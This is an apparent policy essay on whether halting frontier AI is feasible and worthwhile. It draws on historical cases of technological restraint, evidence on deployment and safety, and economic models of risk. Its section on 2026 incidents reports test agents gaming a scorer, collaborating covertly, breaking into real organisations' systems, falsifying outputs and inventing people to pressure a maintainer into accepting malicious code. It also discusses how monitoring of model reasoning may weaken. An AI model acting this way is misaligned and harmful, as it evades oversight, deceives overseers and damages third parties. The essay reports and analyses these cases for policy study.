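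That agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption. The government still classed strong encryption as a munition and generally wouldn't let companies export it. Narayanan and Kapoor recount in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software, and that protesters printed an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. In 1996 the National Academies concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks. Court rulings weakened the controls, and the Clinton administration removed most of them by 2000.

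Vermeer finds that US export controls probably limited the spread of strong encryption, but did not keep it from the determined users the government was most worried about. The controls also led American companies to lose customers to foreign ones, and led engineers to build weak "export-grade" options into security standards. Those options were still causing vulnerabilities decades later.

### What the successes have in common

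| Technology | From evidence or warning to action | Substitute | Producers | How others can detect violations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 to 1987: 13 years | HFCs and similar chemicals | A small number of chemical companies | Air measurements, trade records | Production ended for nearly all uses by 2010 |
| Leaded petrol | 1924 to 1973: 49 years | Unleaded petrol | Very few makers of the additive | Fuel tests | Sales for cars ended worldwide in 2021 |
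| Asbestos | 1930 to 1985 in Britain: 55 years | A different one for each use | Mines in several countries | Tests on materials, import records | Bans in dozens of countries; mining continues |
| Human cloning | 1997 to 1998: 1 year | Fertility treatment, for most people | A few skilled laboratories | Publications, DNA tests | No confirmed human clone |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 to 1974: 1 year | Safer experiments | A small research community | Colleagues, journals, funders | Pause gave way to rules in 1975–76 |
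| Nuclear weapons | 1945 to 1968: 23 years | Protection by an ally | States with enriched uranium or plutonium | Inspections, intelligence, signs of tests | Ten states have acquired them |
| Encryption | Controls came before the commercial market; no measured harm | Foreign products | Anyone with a computer | Almost impossible once software is public | Most controls ended by 2000 |

The dates fit Collingridge's dilemma. Restraint came within about a year where hardly anyone used the technology, but took 13 to 55 years for the three products in wide use. The comparison is a little unfair, since pausing a few experiments is easier than rebuilding the world's refrigerators. Even so, good evidence alone is unlikely to make a government withdraw a popular product quickly.

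The technologies that were successfully stopped tended to have substitutes, so people could still refrigerate food without CFCs and drive without leaded petrol. It also helped when there were few producers and violations left physical traces. Encryption gave the US government none of these advantages. The only good substitute for an American encryption program was a foreign one that worked just as well. Asbestos had substitutes and was easy to detect, which shows that these two conditions are not enough when the producing countries want to keep selling.

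### Existing models and new ones

By these standards, withdrawing open-weight models looks much like the encryption case, because nobody can recall the copies. The copies also stay usable for longer than a refrigerator does. People now mostly abandon an old model because a better one has come out, so a halt to building new models would, if anything, keep existing ones in use for longer.

Because ChatGPT runs on closed models, a government could order OpenAI to shut it down and would know at once whether the company had obeyed. *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses an episode of this kind in June 2026 involving Mythos, an Anthropic model, in which restoration came in stages and depended on evidence. It finds that existing provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to restart it. A general withdrawal would also need a substitute, which is missing. Some users could go back to search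 engines and ordinary software, but many others would turn to an open-weight model, which nobody can monitor.

New frontier models meet more of the conditions. Few companies can build them, the chips come from a handful of suppliers, and the largest training runs are hard to hide. Vermeer thinks nuclear-style governance could suit AI that poses serious risks, needs substantial resources and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Existing models would also be a fairly good substitute for the cancelled ones. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that under a ban ordinary people would mostly notice that "ChatGPT wouldn't change quite so often".

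Ordinary users may find the models of 2026 a good substitute for more capable ones, but a company that hoped to automate its research, or an army that hoped to outdo a rival, wouldn't. An army might accept them if its rival had to accept them too, which is roughly how arms treaties work.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also weakens over time, because better methods could eventually make a dangerous training run about as hard to police as an encryption program. A halt is therefore most like the successful cases when it begins, and it becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts or the later it starts.

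### The wider record of restraint

Seven cases are a small sample. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, gives a much longer list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. About 31 to 38 states considered or started a nuclear weapons programme, and most gave up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons designed to spread "death dust". English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas had identified about 160 candidate cases, though many still needed proper study.

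Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but rarely hear about the weapons that were never built. Historians who do notice an unbuilt weapon may assume it could never have worked.

Sometimes that assumption is correct. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but drivers also had good reason to dislike the batteries. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Cases with an ordinary technical explanation are weaker evidence of whether people can resist a technology that works.

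The research group AI Impacts has tried to avoid this problem by looking for technologies with a large and fairly clear payoff. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three studies by the group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger. One covers geoengineering, which could cool the planet by methods such as putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Geoengineering might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Another covers trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, which might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month earlier. The third covers nuclear power, which several countries have banned or made prohibitively expensive.

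AI Impacts gives much of the credit to social norms backed by regulation. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk its existence, not just a fine. Regulators also have lopsided incentives, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong and rarely thank them for approving something that goes well. These forces can hold back even good technologies. AI Impacts thinks American nuclear regulation is badly mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the country regulates nuclear power, housing and medicine too much, and they take this as evidence that governments can impede a technology. They think the obstacle with AI is that people don't yet understand the danger.

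The study of nuclear power is the most useful of the three here because the technology was already in commercial use. In 1973 the US government expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s. Until 2023, American companies completed no reactor that was begun after 1978. With fewer plants to learn from, engineers made slower progress on cheaper designs, so restricting use also slowed development. Restricting the use of language models may not have the same effect. Existing models would continue to earn money under the kind of halt MIRI wants, and AI Impacts is unsure how much progress toward dangerous AI depends on deployment.

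Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, argues that preventing a new invention is much easier than preventing the spread of an old one. Innovation depends on a few places with money, skilled people and the rule of law, and when regulation destroys one of these clusters, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. For example, new reactors in other countries still use designs from before 1970. This suggests that a halt by the leading countries might gain more time than the replaceability argument implies. Heninger admits that AI research is easier to do remotely, and China already has strong AI companies, so the case is weaker for AI than for reactors.

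### How far the precedents reach

Past cases of restraint show that stopping a technology is possible, and they help to identify what makes it easier. They can't supply a probability for AI, because that would also require counting the technologies that people tried and failed to stop, and nobody has a complete list of either the successes or the failures. Maas is right that people remember the failures more readily, but a survey designed to find restraint will over-represent the successes, and the two biases don't cancel out.

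The more serious objection is that AI combines advantages that earlier technologies had separately. CFCs were profitable but gave no army a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons did, but companies couldn't sell them to a mass market and nobody could copy them by download. Encryption was commercially valuable, useful for intelligence and easy to copy, and the attempt to control it failed. AI Impacts says the main reason to doubt its own cases is that it isn't clear who could have captured the benefits. Much of the value of cheaper nuclear power would have been cleaner air for the whole population, whereas AI companies collect their revenue directly.

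Maas also finds that several conditions that favored restraint in the past are missing or weaker with AI. Abandoning a technology was easier when it needed many years of work with no profitable product along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. Language models make money at every stage, and several companies build them.

Supporters of a halt can answer that they need to stop only large training runs, which are physical and expensive, and not the copying of files. This distinguishes a halt from the encryption controls, though it doesn't remove the commercial and military pressure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for an enforceable means of pausing large training runs, concedes that no existing regime governs computation in the way it proposes, though it draws on older arrangements for inspecting dangerous technologies. It expects voluntary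 agreements to fail because companies and states would gain too much by leaving them.

The historical evidence is also limited in duration. Heninger finds that most of it concerns pauses of about 50 years. A pause that long would be more than enough if researchers needed 20 years to learn how to align a superintelligence, but the evidence is of little use for judging a permanent ban.

A halt might also have to meet a higher standard than any of these cases did. AI Impacts notes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount in use, so that two power plants were about twice as worrying as one. Limiting the number of nuclear-armed states to nine counts as a partial success, and the Montreal Protocol could work despite several years of illegal CFC production because the extra gas did limited damage. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a halt could not allow even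 one successful violation. Penalties after the fact would be useless, so governments would have to make violations extremely difficult to carry out.

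## Whether wide use makes the next models safer or more dangerous

Governments would have less reason to attempt a strict halt if wide use of language models were making later ones safer. People who want to shape the technology think wide use has this effect. They expect users to run into faults while the faults are still small, defenders to get the same tools as attackers, and revenue to pay for safety research. People who want a halt expect revenue to pay mainly for more capable models. They also think that good behaviour in daily use hides faults that appear only at higher capability, and that growing dependence on the models makes it harder to stop building them.

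Both could be partly right. A model might become safer for someone who asks it about a recipe while its successor becomes more dangerous to everyone. The two sides should still expect to see different things:

| What to look at | If use makes later models safer | If use makes them more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults | People meet mild versions first and learn from them | They appear suddenly in more capable models |
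| Known faults | They become rarer with each new model | They persist, or become harder to notice |
| Flaws in software | Defenders fix them before attackers find them | AI finds them faster than anyone can fix them |
| Money | Safety research grows faster than capability | Capability grows at least as fast as safety research |

METR, the testing organisation, wants independent investigators to collect some of this evidence after each incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause.

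### What a billion users can reveal

Wide use exposes rare faults that a company's own tests would probably miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a company that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Among ChatGPT's weekly users, such an answer would appear several times an hour, even if each user had only one conversation a week. Some users will be hurt before the company fixes the fault, but no laboratory can test on that scale.

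A long record of good behaviour also limits how common an unseen fault can be. If a model fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent conversations, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After a billion conversations without a failure, one could be fairly confident that the rate was below three in a billion.

That limit applies only to the same model in similar conversations, not to its successor or to the same model after someone gives it new abilities. For example, a chatbot that can't reach other computers will never break into one, however many people talk to it, so its record doesn't show whether it would do so if given access.

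### The incidents of 2026

The most alarming faults of 2026 were discovered in cybersecurity tests, where testers ask an agent to break into a practice target. OpenAI's agents were taking such a test in July when they broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found during a total of six days at OpenAI.

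About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's summary. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the effort was pointless because the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make.

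OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a mistake they did. The earliest incident was in April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

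The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident on July 28. It had run a test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which an agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

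| Who disclosed it | Models involved | Could customers use them? | Conditions | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly an internal research model; GPT-5.6 Sol, with about 5% of the activity | Only GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal tests with reduced safeguards | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Opus 4.7, and Mythos models for vetted organisations | Tests without the usual product safeguards | Agents broke into three organisations |
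| AISI | Mythos 5 (17 actions) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2 actions) | Not in the form that AISI tested | Tests with internet access and misuse filters off | No evidence of real-world harm |

Some of these models were on sale, but the three incidents in the table all happened in testing. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the breaches. OpenAI says its models are over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Both are the developers' own claims, and METR and Redwood's review didn't cover safeguards.

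Even a hundredfold reduction in the rate of unsanctioned actions may not be enough when use is very wide. AISI saw such actions in about 8 percent of its runs. A product with a hundredth of that rate would still produce about 800 cases in a million equally difficult runs. This figure probably overstates the danger to the public, because few ordinary tasks give an agent occasion to attack anyone, but developers are now giving agents longer and harder work.

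The rates also varied widely between tests. Anthropic found breaches in about 0.004 percent of the runs it reviewed, while AISI's rate for unsanctioned actions was roughly 2,000 times higher. The comparison is crude, since Anthropic counted only successful break-ins and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Still, it shows that a failure rate measured in one setting is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

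These incidents weaken the claim that developers need wide use to discover serious faults, because OpenAI and AISI learned a great deal from agents that no customer was using. They still needed capable models to learn it, so the incidents support building and testing models more than selling them.

### Whether people fix faults while they are small

Cheating on tests is an old problem that developers call reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn its training reward. In OpenAI's best-known example, from about a decade ago, an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI says it has invested heavily in finding and fixing such behaviour.

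The agents that attacked Hugging Face had much the same fault. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents kept looking for a way to succeed, and they were now capable enough to try breaking into another company. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one of the training runs used to produce the internal model. Training then reinforced this probing, which may have made the later behaviour more likely.

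There were warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. An agent left the first note for other agents on May 12, and later that month an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. But the managers who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant this earlier activity was, so OpenAI fixed the immediate problem and resumed the tests. The attack followed within a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as partly a failure of detection and partly a failure to act on what staff had seen.

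AISI made a similar mistake. It had judged that giving earlier models internet access was an acceptable risk and didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

This is awkward for both sides. The fault appeared in milder forms first, as advocates of shaping the technology would expect, rather than staying hidden until the last moment. But OpenAI didn't act on the mild version in time. Learning from small failures requires someone to notice, understand and fix them before the next model makes them worse. Ordinary office confusion was enough to prevent that in the roughly six weeks between the late-May sightings and the attack.

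Developers responded after the damage. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests, and it paused some training. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first saw signs of a problem. Anthropic's search also shows that one company's disclosure can expose faults at another, which is a good reason to favour open reporting.

Weaker evidence suggests that newer models behave better. In Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 recognised that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The newest model, which is still internal, stopped when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic sensibly warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43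 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. The two sets of results don't establish a trend in either direction.

### Giving defenders the tools first

Anthropic tried to give defenders an advantage with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards against misuse.

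SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes a report that a small group in a private online forum got access to the restricted model on the day of the announcement, though apparently not to use it for hacking.

The programme found many flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found and verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain. People have so far rated more than 33,000 of all these flaws as serious.

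Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that over 9,300 patches have been released, or about 7 percent of the flaws found. It also notes that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations. All of these numbers are Anthropic's.

The gap is wider in open-source software. Anthropic's public dashboard gives these totals for November 2:

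| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) records totals of 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches as of early September. Over the next two months, Claude found about 57 more possible flaws for every additional patch.

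Many of the candidates matter less than Claude's ratings suggest. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about security flaws. It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers a fifth of the findings. Schneier complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was asking people to trust results without releasing the details.

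A flaw that a defender has found but not yet fixed becomes more dangerous when attackers get a model that can find it too, not when the defender finds it. Anthropic expects many companies to develop such models soon. So far VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery it attributes to Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring, though most of the findings are still secret and nobody can yet track whether attackers use them.

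Project Glasswing is therefore good evidence for Toner's adaptation buffer, the period in which defenders can prepare before a capability spreads. It does little to support wide use, because the benefit came from letting a few organisations use the model before everyone else. The results also give some support to slowing down. Human maintainers are the bottleneck, so a pause in model improvement could give them time to work through the list, with existing models still helping them.

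Further progress may instead add to the list. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* reports Anthropic's claim that an unreleased model found flaws in those five heavily tested products and turned them into working attacks in the laboratory. Anthropic told the makers beforehand and says fixes are available. Nobody outside the company is reported to have repeated the tests. If the claim is right, software that looks secure against one generation of models may be vulnerable to the next.

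Anthropic has since made it easier for defenders to get help, replacing Project Glasswing in October with three levels of access for vetted security staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested these levels by having Opus 5.5 attempt 10 simulated attacks five times each. Filters blocked all 50 attempts at an ordinary user's level of access. Four attempts succeeded at a defender's level, and 34 succeeded at the level for organisations authorised to simulate attacks.

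This kind of access could have helped Hugging Face's staff in July. The results also suggest that a company can sell a dangerous model while blocking its most dangerous uses. But the test is Anthropic's own, and a criminal who splits an attack into harmless-looking requests would be harder to block than one who asks for the whole attack at once.

### What the biology trial can tell us

Evidence about biological misuse is scarcer. In a randomised trial of 153 inexperienced participants, 5.2 percent of those given access to language models from mid-2025 completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without access.

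These percentages are about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, chance could easily hide a real effect. The group without a model did 1.4 percentage points better, but a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9 points better to 6 points worse. If 6.6 percent succeed without help, the result is compatible with a model nearly doubling the success rate.

The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, which is reassuring because some people feared they would. It can't establish what the models of late 2026 do for beginners, and it provides no evidence about what any model does for a trained biologist.

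Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Recruiting people, running the experiments and analysing the results take time, and companies release better models in the meantime. A developer that waits for such evidence before restricting a model will usually have results only for the previous generation of models.

### Whether oversight is keeping up

One of the most useful ways to monitor a capable agent is to have another model search its written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says its monitors would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face if it had been running them on those tests. The claim is made in hindsight, but the agents' reasoning supports it, since one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

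The agents also tried to make their cheating look legitimate. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified outputs, although the ones investigators saw were easy to notice. The agents' behavior rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people, and some agents refused to take part in the attack on ethical grounds. Human oversight would therefore have had a good chance of working in July if anyone had been monitoring the agents.

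The next model may be harder to supervise by monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate such a problem, so this finding deserves more weight than OpenAI's claims about how well its safeguards work. One model doesn't establish a trend, but advocates of a halt predicted that a method that works on one model would become less reliable on the next, and this finding fits that prediction.

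AI may also improve safety research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on AI systems that carry out alignment research. If they do this well, existing models could help make later ones safer. But this report also comes from the developer. People would have to check the research, and systems that can do it can probably also speed up work on more capable models.

Revenue from wide use also funds both safety and capabilities research. Suppose a company always spends a fifth of its research budget on safety. If its revenue and research budget both double, it spends twice as much on safety, but also twice as much on the capabilities that make safety research necessary. Wide use helps safety catch up only if the company raises safety's share of the budget or gets more from each dollar spent on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved staff to safety work in 2026, though mostly after things had gone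 wrong.

### Whether weaker models warn about stronger ones

People could have used much weaker systems to predict the kind of fault that led to the Hugging Face attack, but they didn't predict its scale. A boat going in circles harms nobody, and it gives little idea of what will happen when hundreds of agents with the same fault can share what they learn. AISI likewise said the deception it saw was more extensive and severe than it had expected.

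For most technology, this would be an acceptable way to learn. But when humanity gets no second attempt, correctly guessing the kind of fault would be of little use without also correctly guessing its scale.

Mythos 5 went ahead because it had concluded that it was in a simulation, so its behavior depended on what it believed about the test. If later models behave well whenever they think the consequences are real, as Anthropic's newest model did, the tests overstate the danger. But a model that was waiting for a real opportunity to misbehave could produce the same good results.

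On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That seems too pessimistic, because companies are running more agents than ever, many of them unreliable, so more visible failures are likely. But a model that could hide its behaviour better would give less warning, which is a good reason not to count on another.

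The prediction that wide use will make models safer is right about faults that people encounter every day and about software whose owners can patch it quickly. It is less convincing about the next frontier models, because wide use wasn't needed for either the warnings of 2026, which came mainly from tests, or the best defensive results, which came from a restricted release.

The evidence from frontier models better supports the pessimistic prediction, because greater capability made a known fault much more dangerous and developers were slow to react. The prediction is still too strong if it implies that experience with current models is worthless. Amodei was right that researchers can learn far more from the agents of 2026 than from the models of 2023. They could continue to study those agents during a halt if its rules allowed the research. A halt would keep them from learning how a more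 capable model fails, but it would also avoid the danger of such a failure.

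## What a halt would cost and how much risk would justify it

During a halt, patients, companies and consumers would wait longer for any benefits of more capable models. Some patients would die before a cure arrived. Whether a halt is justified depends on how much harm the delay does and how much the danger falls in the meantime.

### Losing a service and losing an improvement

Withdrawing existing models would take away something people already have, while the kind of halt most supporters propose would deprive them only of future improvements. Evidence that people benefit from existing models therefore counts directly against withdrawal, but against a halt only if it helps predict what later models would add.

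During a halt, people could still get more out of existing models as they learned to use them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review) from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with practice. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

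Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check, and increasingly approved them without comment. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, and He and colleagues consider its result closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

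Three new frontier models came out during the study, and the researchers couldn't separate their effects from those of practice. If there had been a halt in the summer of 2025, the company would have missed much of the gain if it came mostly from the new models, but little if it came mostly from practice.

### From writing code to using it

AI coding tools may increase the amount of code written more than the amount of useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Autocomplete tools raised the number of saved changes by 40 percent. The total gain was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. Yet releases of finished software rose by only about 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Demirer and colleagues also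 found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They blame human bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so AI can't easily replace people. In the standard economic formula, if the two start out equally important and human effort stays the same, even unlimited AI raises output by only 26 percent (2^(1/3) − 1).

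*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect across 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States but raised quarterly output by only 3.6 percent.

There is some good evidence from medicine too. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their decisions. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI took part in the study, and fewer errors don't always mean healthier patients, but these were real patients in ordinary clinics. A halt would let the clinics keep such a tool.

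None of these studies can show what future models would be worth. A model that only writes code faster would add little if the work still has to wait for people, but one that could also do those people's part might add a great deal. Amodei's hope that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years depends on the second kind of model.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones assumes that AI turns out to be enormously useful and asks how much danger people should accept in return. In the simple model with which Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins, running advanced AI raises consumption at a rate *g* a year but has a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. After *T* years people stop and keep the income they have gained. (Stopping in this model is therefore more like a halt than a withdrawal.)

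Jones first assumes log utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. He also needs the value of being alive at all. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly *v* = 6 years of consumption. The best *T* then maximises

e^(−*δT*) × (*v* + *gT*).

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives, and the second is how good life is if it does. Another year adds *g* to the second factor but carries a chance *δ* of losing all of it. People should stop when the two are equal, at *g* = *δ*(*v* + *gT*), which gives

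*T* = 1/*δ* − *v*/*g*.

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, *T* is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over those 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

This surprising answer depends heavily on both the assumed risk and the assumed growth rate. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so people should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". At a 1 percent risk, people should run the AI only if growth exceeds 6 percent a year, and the American economy has grown by about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. Jones chose 10 percent to give AI the benefit of the doubt, but the coding studies don't support a figure that high.

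Log utility may also overstate the value of growth, because people who already live comfortably may gain less from each further doubling of consumption. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value, and γ is 1 for log utility. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, however wealthy people become. The best *T* then falls from 40 years to 4.5, with a 4 percent risk of extinction. When γ is 3, it falls to 2.4 years, with a 2 percent risk.

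The answer changes again if people live longer. In his second model, Jones assumes that adopting AI carries a single risk of extinction, and calculates the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is 2 percent growth without AI.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

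The best economic argument against a halt is about medicine. Halving mortality here means that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. When γ is 2 or 3, this matters more than infinite wealth, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Someone who accepts a γ of 2 should refuse a 10 percent risk of extinction for wealth but could accept it for a doubled lifespan.

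Both models compare using AI with giving it up, although Jones notes that waiting may be best if safety research can lower the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is best in some cases.

### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

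In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. Launching it with a risk *x* of killing everyone gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

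Those limits apply to a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research lower the risk while people wait, and calculates the wait that gives existing people the most expected years of life:

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
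| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it achieves almost nothing, they usually gain little by waiting. The best wait also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year 3 percent less than the one before, the best wait for a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year rises from zero to 29 years.

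Bostrom would rather pause late than early. He expects researchers to learn most once they have the actual system to study, so he favours moving quickly until it exists and then holding it back for months or a few years. A premature pause could make people less willing to pause again when it would help more. He also fears that a government would exempt its army, or that a temporary ban would become permanent.

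A late pause works only if developers recognise the right moment and can still stop. Scher argued for halting early on the grounds that nobody knows where the dangerous line is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during testing, before any full release. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

### Future generations

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. In his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this alarming from someone whose earlier work stressed how many people could live in the future. If those people count, extinction would mean the loss of vastly more than 8.3 billion lives, and even a slightly better chance of avoiding it would justify a few years' delay.

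In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic points out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answers that concern for existing people is only one part of a plausible moral view, and that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on anyone in the distant future. That is true, but people can care less about future generations than about their own and still think it would be terrible if there were none.

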